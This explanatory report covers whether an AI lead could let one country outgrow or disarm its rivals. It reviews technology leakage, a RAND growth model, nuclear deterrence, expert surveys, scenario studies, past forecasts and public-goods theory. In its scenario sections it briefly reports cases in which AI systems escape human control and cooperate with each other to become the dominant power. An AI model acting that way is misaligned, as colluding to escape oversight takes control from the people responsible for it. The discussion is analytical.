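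Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the world, the US government would have to forbid many of these profitable sales. The White House paper describes roughly the opposite policy, which is to establish American dominance by exporting technology. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and that an American-led bloc excluding authoritarian countries is the most likely to try.

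### How advances leak

Open-weight models spread most easily, sometimes from China to the United States. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published in November 2026 on American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, chose the models because they were cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo, and wanted to keep such models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. China gains less control this way than a chip supplier would, because it can't switch off a model that an American company has downloaded, though it can stop releasing new ones.

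Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, giving it the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating all the work behind it. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 outputs from its own R1 to improve six smaller open models. Distillation also works on closed models, because the developer needs only their answers. A company can limit it by watching for suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning, but customers still see the answers they buy and can train on them.

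Sometimes a rival needs only a hint to reproduce an advance in AI. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that results improved as the model used more computation on a question. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

Spies can steal the method for training a model or the model itself. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, though a thief would still need chips to run it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

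Smugglers supply some of those chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which smugglers had relabelled with a made-up company's name. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. This is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number that had reached China by the end of that year, so either the authorities catch very little or the estimate is too high.

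Falling costs spread AI even without theft. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million next year, $11 million after three years and little more than $1 million after five, even if chips got no cheaper. But the leader benefits from the same improvements and can spend its $300 million on a more capable system. Falling costs therefore put a fixed level of ability, including a dangerous one, within reach of more countries but do little to change who is ahead.

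### Invention, adoption and lasting leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models when an AI lead fades and when it grows. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Copying shrinks the gaps, while several feedbacks widen them. Better AI may directly produce better AI, or wide use may generate data that improves the technology. Higher income also pays for more hardware.

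A lead can grow even without self-improving AI. If hardware isn't scarce, the condition is

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β is how much wider use improves the technology, ρ is how much better technology widens use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the leads in quality and use fade. In one of Sytsma's examples both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right side is 0.04, but both feedbacks are 0.9, so the left side is 0.81 and the lead grows.

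Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs involved self-improving AI. In the remaining runs the lead grew, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

These proportions depend on the values Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities. The parameter for self-improvement was drawn evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero means that a lead in AI quality helps the leader improve its AI faster. Five-eighths of the range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed self-improving AI. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace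 human labour. Its useful result is that the gap depends heavily on self-improvement, which is why METR's findings are so important here.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts much less weight on who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, throughout its economy over several decades. German firms led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding thinks the deciding factor was a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to each industry, and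 the schools and technical standards that supported them.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country with the second-best models could gain more than the inventor if it used them in more factories, offices and hospitals. It also suggests a different reading of the House report, because the American companies that use cheap Chinese models may be raising American productivity. Ding thinks China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that counts of papers and models therefore exaggerate its prospects. According to Segal, the middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, but he warns that they may never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself.

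Ding's evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions, none of which involved a technology that could do an engineer's job. If AI can work out how to install itself in a factory, a shortage of engineers will matter less and adoption could take years instead of decades. Somebody would still have to buy the machinery, change the regulations and persuade people to trust the results. Ding's argument is strongest for ordinary economic growth over decades and weakest if a leader converts a short burst of research into military power.

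### Could a leader disarm its rivals?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, expects that advanced AI might give one nation the ability to disable other countries' militaries, nuclear arsenals included, with little retaliation. A commenter objected that the post never explained how. At a minimum, the leader would have to do the following:

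1. Get far enough ahead in AI to design much better weapons, sensors or cyberattacks than its rivals have.
2. Build them in large numbers, which takes factories and time.
3. Finish before its rivals copy the technology, find countermeasures or attack.
4. Become able to attack a nuclear-armed rival without suffering a devastating reply.
5. Trust its calculations enough to act on them, or make its rivals believe that it would.

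The fourth step is the hardest. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit nuclear deterrence with a central part in preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since each expected the other to destroy it if it attacked. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across nearly all mental work.) Outgrowing a nuclear power would not be enough to dominate it, because economic size doesn't remove this threat. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over Moscow on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

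Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a rival's retaliation: destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, cutting the communications its leaders would use to order a launch, or shooting down its missiles after launch.

**Submarines** are hard to find because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Trackers have had a temporary advantage before. For parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than modern ones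 and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but even then it could not have destroyed them all.

An attacker has almost no room for error, since a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, it is only about 90 per cent. These figures assume that the outcome for each submarine is independent, which may be wrong, because a breakthrough in sensors could expose them all at once or an unnoticed flaw in the attacker's system could spare them all.

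**Mobile missiles.** Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. These trucks are a more promising target for AI, which can search satellite images far faster than human analysts and shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. But the defender can build decoys, put netting over more roads or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires good AI. Retaliation in general needs little advanced technology. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment.

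**Communications and missile defence.** Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least sure about cyberattacks, because outsiders don't know how vulnerable the command networks are. An attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. A missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and Russia has far more missiles. Decoy warheads are also much cheaper than interceptors.

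Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that these obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. A country with a large AI lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that scan the sea with radar and lasers, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. Pimpale thinks this could become realistic by the mid-2030s.

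Pimpale's example requires costs to fall by a factor of 100, but he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. That would bring the $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a factor of ten looks ambitious on his own evidence from two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale has a good answer to the claim that defenders will adapt: each countermeasure also costs money, and a country without the best AI may pay more for it. His argument applies better to new submarines and silos than to netting and decoy trucks.

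Both sides accept that speed matters. Lalwani conceded that a very fast takeoff, in which AI quickly went from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could change the conclusion, because rivals might have no time to respond. Winter-Levy added that AI might invent methods nobody can now foresee. In either case, new systems would still have to be built. Missile defences take years to develop, and rivals would see thousands of new satellites going up. They could use those years to hide their weapons better, to demand a treaty or, more dangerously, to attack before the system was ready.

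## What forecasters and scenario studies expect

Nobody can yet measure whether a lead in AI will grow or shrink over the next decade, so governments have to rely on expert judgement when they plan. Some institutes survey experts about what they expect, and others write scenarios that describe what would follow from certain assumptions.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign-policy experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035 and how well the world would govern it. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that 46 per cent expected the ability to stay with two or three actors and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens. Respondents answered with a slider from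 0 to 100, and most answers were towards the two ends, with only 10 per cent between 40 and 60.

A shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, attributes the split to two views of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power, more data and larger size. One camp expects the pattern to hold, which would keep frontier AI too expensive for all but a few. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make frontier models small and cheap. Some of the disagreement may be over wording, because what counts as frontier AI changes over time. A person who expects dozens of countries to have today's best AI by 2035 could agree with one who expects three companies to have the best AI of 2035, yet they might put the slider at opposite ends.

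The question also counts developers rather than poles. The result would be equally concentrated whether the leaders were three American companies, which would put one country in front, or one American and one Chinese company, which would put two countries in front.

Respondents agreed much more about governance. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, more than 80 per cent chose a score below 50, and the median was 29. Only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Three-quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 per cent thought AI labs would gain the most. Respondents most often said that a binding multilateral agreement might come about through a prior deal between the United States and China.

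CFR also asked what could change these forecasts. The table gives the share of respondents who expected each effect.

| Event | Who can build frontier AI | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| A government nationalises a frontier lab | Fewer actors (over 60%) | No figure published |
| Serious AI accident | Fewer actors (over 60%) | More coherent (over 70%) |
| Major open-source frontier release | More actors (over 65%) | No figure published |
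| Global South countries pool compute | More actors (over 65%) | No figure published |
| US–China conflict | Fewer actors (53%) | More fragmented (53%) |
| Binding international treaty | Fewer actors (43%) | More coherent (over 70%) |
| Large protests against AI | Little effect (54%) | More coherent (44%), little effect (35%) |

A binding treaty makes governance more coherent almost by definition, so the answer on accidents is more informative. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought an accident would make little difference to governance. Respondents did not say how likely an accident was, so CFR's shorter article goes too far in calling one the most likely trigger for change. Brandt and Segal were surprised that so many respondents expected a treaty to concentrate AI. They suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control agreements, which limited the number of countries with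 the weapon.

The sample is narrow. CFR recruited from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 84 per cent of those who gave a location were in North America, against 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what people in Beijing or Delhi expect. While 73 per cent of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, only 39 per cent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly.

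Answers differed even more by age. Of the 95 respondents aged 65 or over, the largest group, 32 per cent expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of the 64 people aged 50 to 64 and 61 per cent of the 65 people aged 35 to 49. About 57 per cent of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so the overall majority for spread depends on the oldest group. But the two younger groups include only 129 people, too few to establish a firm majority the other way.

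### Scenarios and the assumptions behind them

In a scenario study, researchers pick a few uncertain variables, give each one different values and describe the worlds that result. Their choice of variables largely determines what they can find.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes eight scenarios that combine two variables. The first is whether several actors race closely to build AGI or one actor leads. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. The team tested drafts in 26 interviews and chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood.

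Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor, but their grid can't show this. Because the result is one of the two variables, every result appears once with many developers and once with a single leader. The detailed assumptions explain more:

- **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, and the United States and its allies together keep chips from their rivals.
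- **Cold War 2:** AGI is expensive, but the United States and China can both afford it and reach rough parity.
- **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap and easy to copy, so both great powers lose ground to smaller states, companies and criminals.
- **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which Washington and Beijing both secretly evade because verification is patchy.
- **The New '90s:** AI favours attackers, so the US government takes direct control of it, and everyone else falls more than a year behind.
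- **Authoritarian Advantage:** AI gives autocrats better surveillance and more honest advice, while democracies struggle with unemployment and disinformation.
- **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape control, cooperate with each other and become the dominant power.
- **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears permanent inferiority and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan.

The New '90s would also require the United States to depend far less on other countries than it does now. As long as the country needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its best chips, the coalition of democracies is the more plausible route to American leadership.

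*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sets out five scenarios, each with two endings. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which is either true or false. They include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether developers can keep very capable AI aligned with their goals, whether the American lead over China is under a year, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have agreed binding limits. The nine factors allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

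Two of its reasons for discarding combinations are doubtful. The team removed every world with a US–China arms race but no AI that greatly speeds up AI research, arguing that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. Yet Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, even though battleships could not speed up their own development. The team also decided that, without a treaty, no developer could be a year ahead of everyone else while the American lead over China was under a year. This is right if the leading developer is American, but a Chinese developer with a year's lead would meet both conditions, so the rule also removes the world in which China wins.

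The team kept five scenarios: The Plateau, in which progress stalls and AI spreads; Big AI, in which a few American companies dominate; Diplomacy, in which a major incident slows development; Arms Race, between the United States and China; and Takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, the team gave Takeoff an ending with developers in many countries. It deliberately assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

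The Plateau already looks wrong. It describes progress flattening by late 2026 for lack of good data, but METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. Big AI has been more accurate, correctly expecting a chip shortage to hold China back. But it also expected strict limits on open models, and American companies are now adopting open models from China.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views mainly by whether they expect AI far beyond human ability to arrive soon and, if so, whether they think its developers can control it. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect such AI soon, think it can be controlled, and believe the first to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" also expect it soon but think humanity will lose control of it.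 Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing balance between states.

This scheme omits superintelligence that its owners can control but rivals quickly copy. The dominance doctrine rules out that case by assuming that once AI automates AI research, any gap between rivals can only widen. RAND's Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier both depend on the opposite assumption.

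| Outcome | RAND | Centre for Future Generations | Doctrine | Assumptions that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state or alliance leads | Multilateral Coalition, The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage | Big AI, through American companies | Dominance | Rivals can't copy the leader, and AI stays under control |
| Two states compete | Cold War 2, Mushroom Cloud Computing | Arms Race | None | AI is expensive, but both can pay |
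| Many actors have powerful AI | The Wild Frontier | The Plateau, one ending of Takeoff | None | AI is cheap or easy to copy |
| Companies overpower governments | None | One ending of Big AI | Some versions of replacement | AI is expensive, and governments don't step in |
| AI escapes control | The AGI Coup | One ending of Takeoff | Extinction | Developers can't align very capable AI |
| Governments limit AI | The Corked Bottle | Diplomacy | None | A serious accident comes first |

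The number of powers in these scenarios depends mostly on how much AI costs and how easily others can copy it. Whether there is one developer or twenty, AI could still escape human control. In both scenarios where governments limit AI, they do so only after an accident, and the limits might not hold in either (one ending of Diplomacy is called Unstable Pause).

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on some of the same people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, advised the Centre for Future Generations and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which RAND and Amadori et al. both cite. Jeff Alstott of RAND also advised the Centre and is thanked in the RAND study for his support. RAND has no scenario in which companies dominate governments, although three-quarters of CFR's respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states.

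### Surveys on a multipolar order

General surveys cover polarity more directly. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7 per cent expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036 and 4 per cent expected China to be. About nine in ten expected either a bipolar world of American and Chinese blocs or a multipolar one.

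Their answers on particular kinds of power show why they expected no single winner. Nearly three-quarters thought the United States would have the strongest military, but 58 per cent thought China would be the top economic power. On technological innovation, 47 per cent chose the United States and 44 per cent chose China. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. Such a war would threaten the world's main source of advanced chips. One ending of Arms Race is set during a war over Taiwan, and RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing could begin with one.

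Most respondents (58 per cent) also expected AGI to exist by 2036, while only 11 per cent expected a single dominant power. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 per cent expected AGI without a dominant power. These respondents either reject the dominance doctrine or think its effects will take longer to appear.

The sample for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) also leans towards Americans, with 231 American citizens but only four Indians and one Chinese citizen. About three-quarters of respondents were over 50.

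Respondents to the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey had similar expectations. According to MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026*, 68 per cent expected a multipolar or fragmented order over the next ten years, and 6 per cent expected a revival of the unipolar one. The more popular answer combines two different outcomes, since a world with three strong poles could have clear leaders, while a fragmented one might have none. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents also ranked the harmful effects of AI 30th among global risks over two years but fifth over ten.

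### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have predicted the end of American primacy before. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), the political scientist Christopher Layne argued that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. He reasoned that a single great power frightens other states into building up their strength, and that uneven economic growth gives some of them the means. New great powers had risen in this way against France in the seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth. He expected Japan and Germany to be among the next.

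By most counts the world was still unipolar when the deadline passed. Japan and Germany had the money, but they stayed under American military protection and did not try to match American forces. Layne wrote in 2012 that unipolarity really was ending this time, mainly because of China.

Herman Kahn had expected even more of Japan, predicting in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) that it would become an economic giant and eventually seek to be a military superpower as well. The economic prediction looked right for 25 years. In 1995 Japan's economy was a little over 70 per cent the size of the American one at market exchange rates, a higher ratio than China's in 2025. Then Japan stagnated, the yen fell and the American economy kept growing. By 2023 Japan's ratio was down to about 15 per cent.

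The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984. The 1980 edition moved the date to between 2002 and 2012. Few specialists predicted the Soviet Union's breakup in 1991, which was the largest change in the distribution of power since 1945.

Forecasters first brought forward the date when they expected China's GDP to pass America's, then pushed it back. In 2003 Goldman Sachs expected this around 2040, and a few years later it changed the date to 2027. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Atlantic Council, commenting on the survey by Aylward and colleagues, report that Goldman's date in 2022 was about 2035 and that Bloomberg Economics moved its own from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s. Lipsky and Yin calculate 2041 if growth continues at its 2025 rates, and they think the survey's respondents are very likely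 wrong to expect China to lead by 2036. Some respondents may have meant manufacturing or trade, or GDP adjusted for local prices, by which China is already ahead.

These dates move so much because they depend on a small difference between two growth rates. Take an American economy of $30 trillion and a Chinese one of $19 trillion, with no change in exchange rates or relative prices. The time China needs to catch up is

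ln(30 ÷ 19) ÷ ln((1 + c) ÷ (1 + a))

where c is China's yearly growth rate and a is America's. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund projected that in 2024 China would grow by 5.5 per cent and the United States by 1.6 per cent. At those rates China would catch up in 12 years. The actual figures for 2024 were 5 and 2.8 per cent, which give 22 years. Some analysts think China grew by only 2.5 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would never catch an America growing at its 2024 pace.

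AI forecasts are just as sensitive over a shorter period. An earlier RAND paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. Just over a year later, DeepSeek's R1 led many people to revise that view, though American models kept the overall lead. The paper also stated that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear weapons. But the 2025 study, which shares four authors with it, treats export controls on chips as one of the main ways to influence how many actors can build AGI.

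A few famous mistakes don't show how often forecasts fail, because people remember bad predictions better than good ones. Still, most of these forecasts went wrong because they extended recent growth for decades or assumed that a rich country would turn its wealth into military power. China has already gone far in turning wealth into military power. It has a large nuclear arsenal and, unlike Japan, no American protection, so Japan's example is a poor reason to dismiss it as a future pole. Extending recent trends too far is the greater danger in current forecasts. Forecasters could come to see an American-led world as inevitable after a few more years of fast American AI progress, or as impossible after one cheap Chinese breakthrough.

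The surveys are therefore better evidence of what foreign-policy experts believe in 2026 than of how many poles there will be in 2036. An AI agreement meant to last ten years should not depend on the United States or China keeping its present rank. Mistaken forecasts can also do harm when leaders act on them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises at RAND in which participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Chinese leaders who shared that belief and thought they were losing might take the risks described in Mushroom Cloud Computing, even if the American lead would have faded on its own.

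## How many states a rule needs

Forecasters can't say how many poles there will be in 2036, but the number matters more for some dangers than for others. One rich country could pay to deflect an asteroid and save everybody. But to wipe out a disease, health workers have to reach every country where people still catch it, and a single government that keeps them out can undo other countries' work.

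### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

Economists call protection from such dangers a public good because nobody can keep others from benefiting and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples. A country benefits whether or not it contributes, so it is tempted to free ride, or leave the contributing to others.

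Individual efforts can add up in different ways. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for turning separate efforts x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on into a total level of protection X:

- **Best effort:** X is the largest single effort, as with deflecting an asteroid.
- **Total effort:** X is the sum of all efforts, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions.
- **Weakest effort:** X is the smallest single effort, as with eradicating a disease.

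Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1. Protection is 9 under the best-effort rule, 15 under the total-effort rule and 1 under the weakest-effort rule. If the first country adds 3 to its own effort, the figures become 12, 18 and 1. If it adds the 3 to the third country's effort instead, they become 9, 18 and 4. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-effort rule, so a rich state that wants to eradicate one should spend its money abroad.

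The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to states in *Why Cooperate?*, and a post by AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his scheme. He added mutual restraint, where countries agree not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they choose a common standard. Enforcement is seldom a problem for best effort or coordination, but it is for total effort and restraint. Restraint resembles the weakest-effort rule, since one breach may cause a disaster. The incentives differ, though, because a country with smallpox wants to get rid of it, while a country with a powerful weapon may want to keep it.

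Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in the laboratory. Players did the least free riding under the weakest-effort rule and the most under the best-effort rule. These players knew what they were aiming for, but Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, hid the level of effort that a group had to reach. Hiding it did the most damage under the weakest-effort rule, where nobody can make up for a player who gives too little. Governments limiting AI would face the same difficulty, because nobody knows at what size a training run becomes dangerous.

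### The smallest group that gains

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many people must cooperate to be better off than if nobody did, even when everyone else contributes nothing. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) used this idea to dispute the view that international cooperation needs a dominant state, arguing that a few large states can fill that role if they gain enough between them. *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (Hovi and Rasch 1986) rejected Snidal's argument as faulty but reached a similar conclusion with a different model.

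Suppose a rule costs 60 to run and brings the world benefits of 100, which states receive in proportion to their share of the world economy. Any group of states can pay the cost, and a group gains by doing so if its members together hold more than 60 per cent of the world economy.

| Distribution | Smallest group that gains | Its benefit | Its gain after costs | Pairs of negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
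| One state has 70% | 1 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| The largest two have 40% and 30% | 2 | 70 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten states have 10% each | 7 | 70 | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a rule costs 60 and brings benefits worth 100, which states receive in proportion to their share of world power. A state with 70 per cent of that power would pay the whole cost alone and still end up 10 ahead. Two states that hold 70 per cent between them would also be 10 ahead if they shared the cost. Among ten equal states, six would only break even, so it takes seven to gain the same 10. Seven governments have far more to settle between them than two, since a group of n states contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 21 for seven states and one for two.

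In the middle case, if many small states share the remaining 30 per cent, the largest state could do without its main rival only by signing up more than two-thirds of that remainder. The rival could not do without the largest state, because even with every small state it would reach only 60 per cent. The largest state can therefore block the rule, while its rival can only make it harder to organise.

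In 2023, the United States, China and the EU together had about 60 per cent of world GDP. They would roughly break even on the rule and would want Japan or India to join. If the rule cost 20 instead of 60, the United States could pay for it alone and still gain. So even in a multipolar world, one state can have reason to pay for a cheap rule against a large danger.

### Quarrels, free riders and cheats

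The states in the smallest group still have to agree on how to split the cost of 60. The state with 40 per cent will pay at most 40 and its rival at most 30, so any workable deal has the larger state paying between 30 and 40. An equal split would leave the smaller state with no gain. A split in proportion to size would have them pay about 34 and 26. They could argue over the difference for years while the danger grows.

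Free riding is worse among the ten equal states. Seven states each contribute about 8.6 for a net gain of 1.4, while the three outsiders contribute nothing and gain 10. Every state would rather be an outsider. But none of the seven wants to leave, because the remaining six would no longer gain and might give up the rule. With eight members, any one could leave and still get the full benefit. The agreement therefore tends to stay small, even though a larger one would divide the contributions more fairly. Barrett (1999) notes that without a common government, states may be unable to sustain the best result for them all.

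Some states will also sign and then cheat, and the risk that at least one cheats rises with the number of members. If the others can't detect the breach, they will keep making sacrifices for protection they no longer have.

The calculation also assumes that powerful states have the most to gain from a rule, but in AI they may think they have the least to gain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that the states best able to regulate AI are the least interested in doing so. The British think tank Chatham House argues that Washington sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty, and that Beijing can't accept inspections that would show outsiders its companies' model weights. A state with 70 per cent of the world's compute will not accept a burden of 60 for a rule it values at only 20.

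Paying for a rule is different from obeying it. One state may be willing to pay for an entire vaccination campaign, but the campaign still fails if another state refuses to take part.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was a weakest-effort problem, and the world solved it during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed eradication to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. The United States supplied money and experts, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified WHO campaign that began in 1967.

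That campaign cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine to keep the disease out, so it could have paid the whole bill and recovered the money in about two years. But the disease was still circulating in around 30 countries, and any one of them could have made the campaign fail. Ethiopia's government was at first reluctant to divert effort from malaria. Officials in Somalia, where the last natural infection occurred in 1977, concealed cases.

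Donors paid part of the cost of eradicating smallpox, and each country gained from being rid of the disease, so governments had reason to take part even though no treaty punished refusal. Smallpox was also easy to find because it caused a distinctive rash and infected only humans. International commissions declared a country free of smallpox only after two years of searching without a new case.

The Soviet government agreed to eradicate smallpox but secretly produced the virus as a weapon, which became more dangerous as other countries stopped vaccinating. Even when every state wants to obey a rule, some may still be tempted to act in ways that require a separate rule.

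### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The damage depends on total emissions, wherever they come from. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited these gases and later phased them out.

The United States led the negotiations and had good reason to, because its own government estimated that it would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency put the long-run cost to the country at $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted and $3.6 trillion if the others joined.

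The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a few large consumers could have delayed it. China and India used little of the gases in 1987, but their use was growing and could later have undone the protocol. They joined in the early 1990s, after richer countries set up a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes.

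Members also refused to trade in CFCs or products containing them with countries that stayed outside. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that free riding is less of a problem in trade than in protecting the climate, because a country can deny trade to outsiders. Linking trade to climate protection can at best create a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. That is an improvement because states coordinate fairly easily but struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate, as Barrett (2016) found in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*.

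Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists found the breach by sampling air far from the source, but nobody can detect a secret training run that way.

### The Pandemic Agreement

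The WHO Pandemic Agreement addresses several kinds of problem. One laboratory's vaccine can protect the whole world, but a new disease can spread from whichever country is slowest to notice it. WHO's member states adopted the agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* gives the committee vote as 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, took no part.

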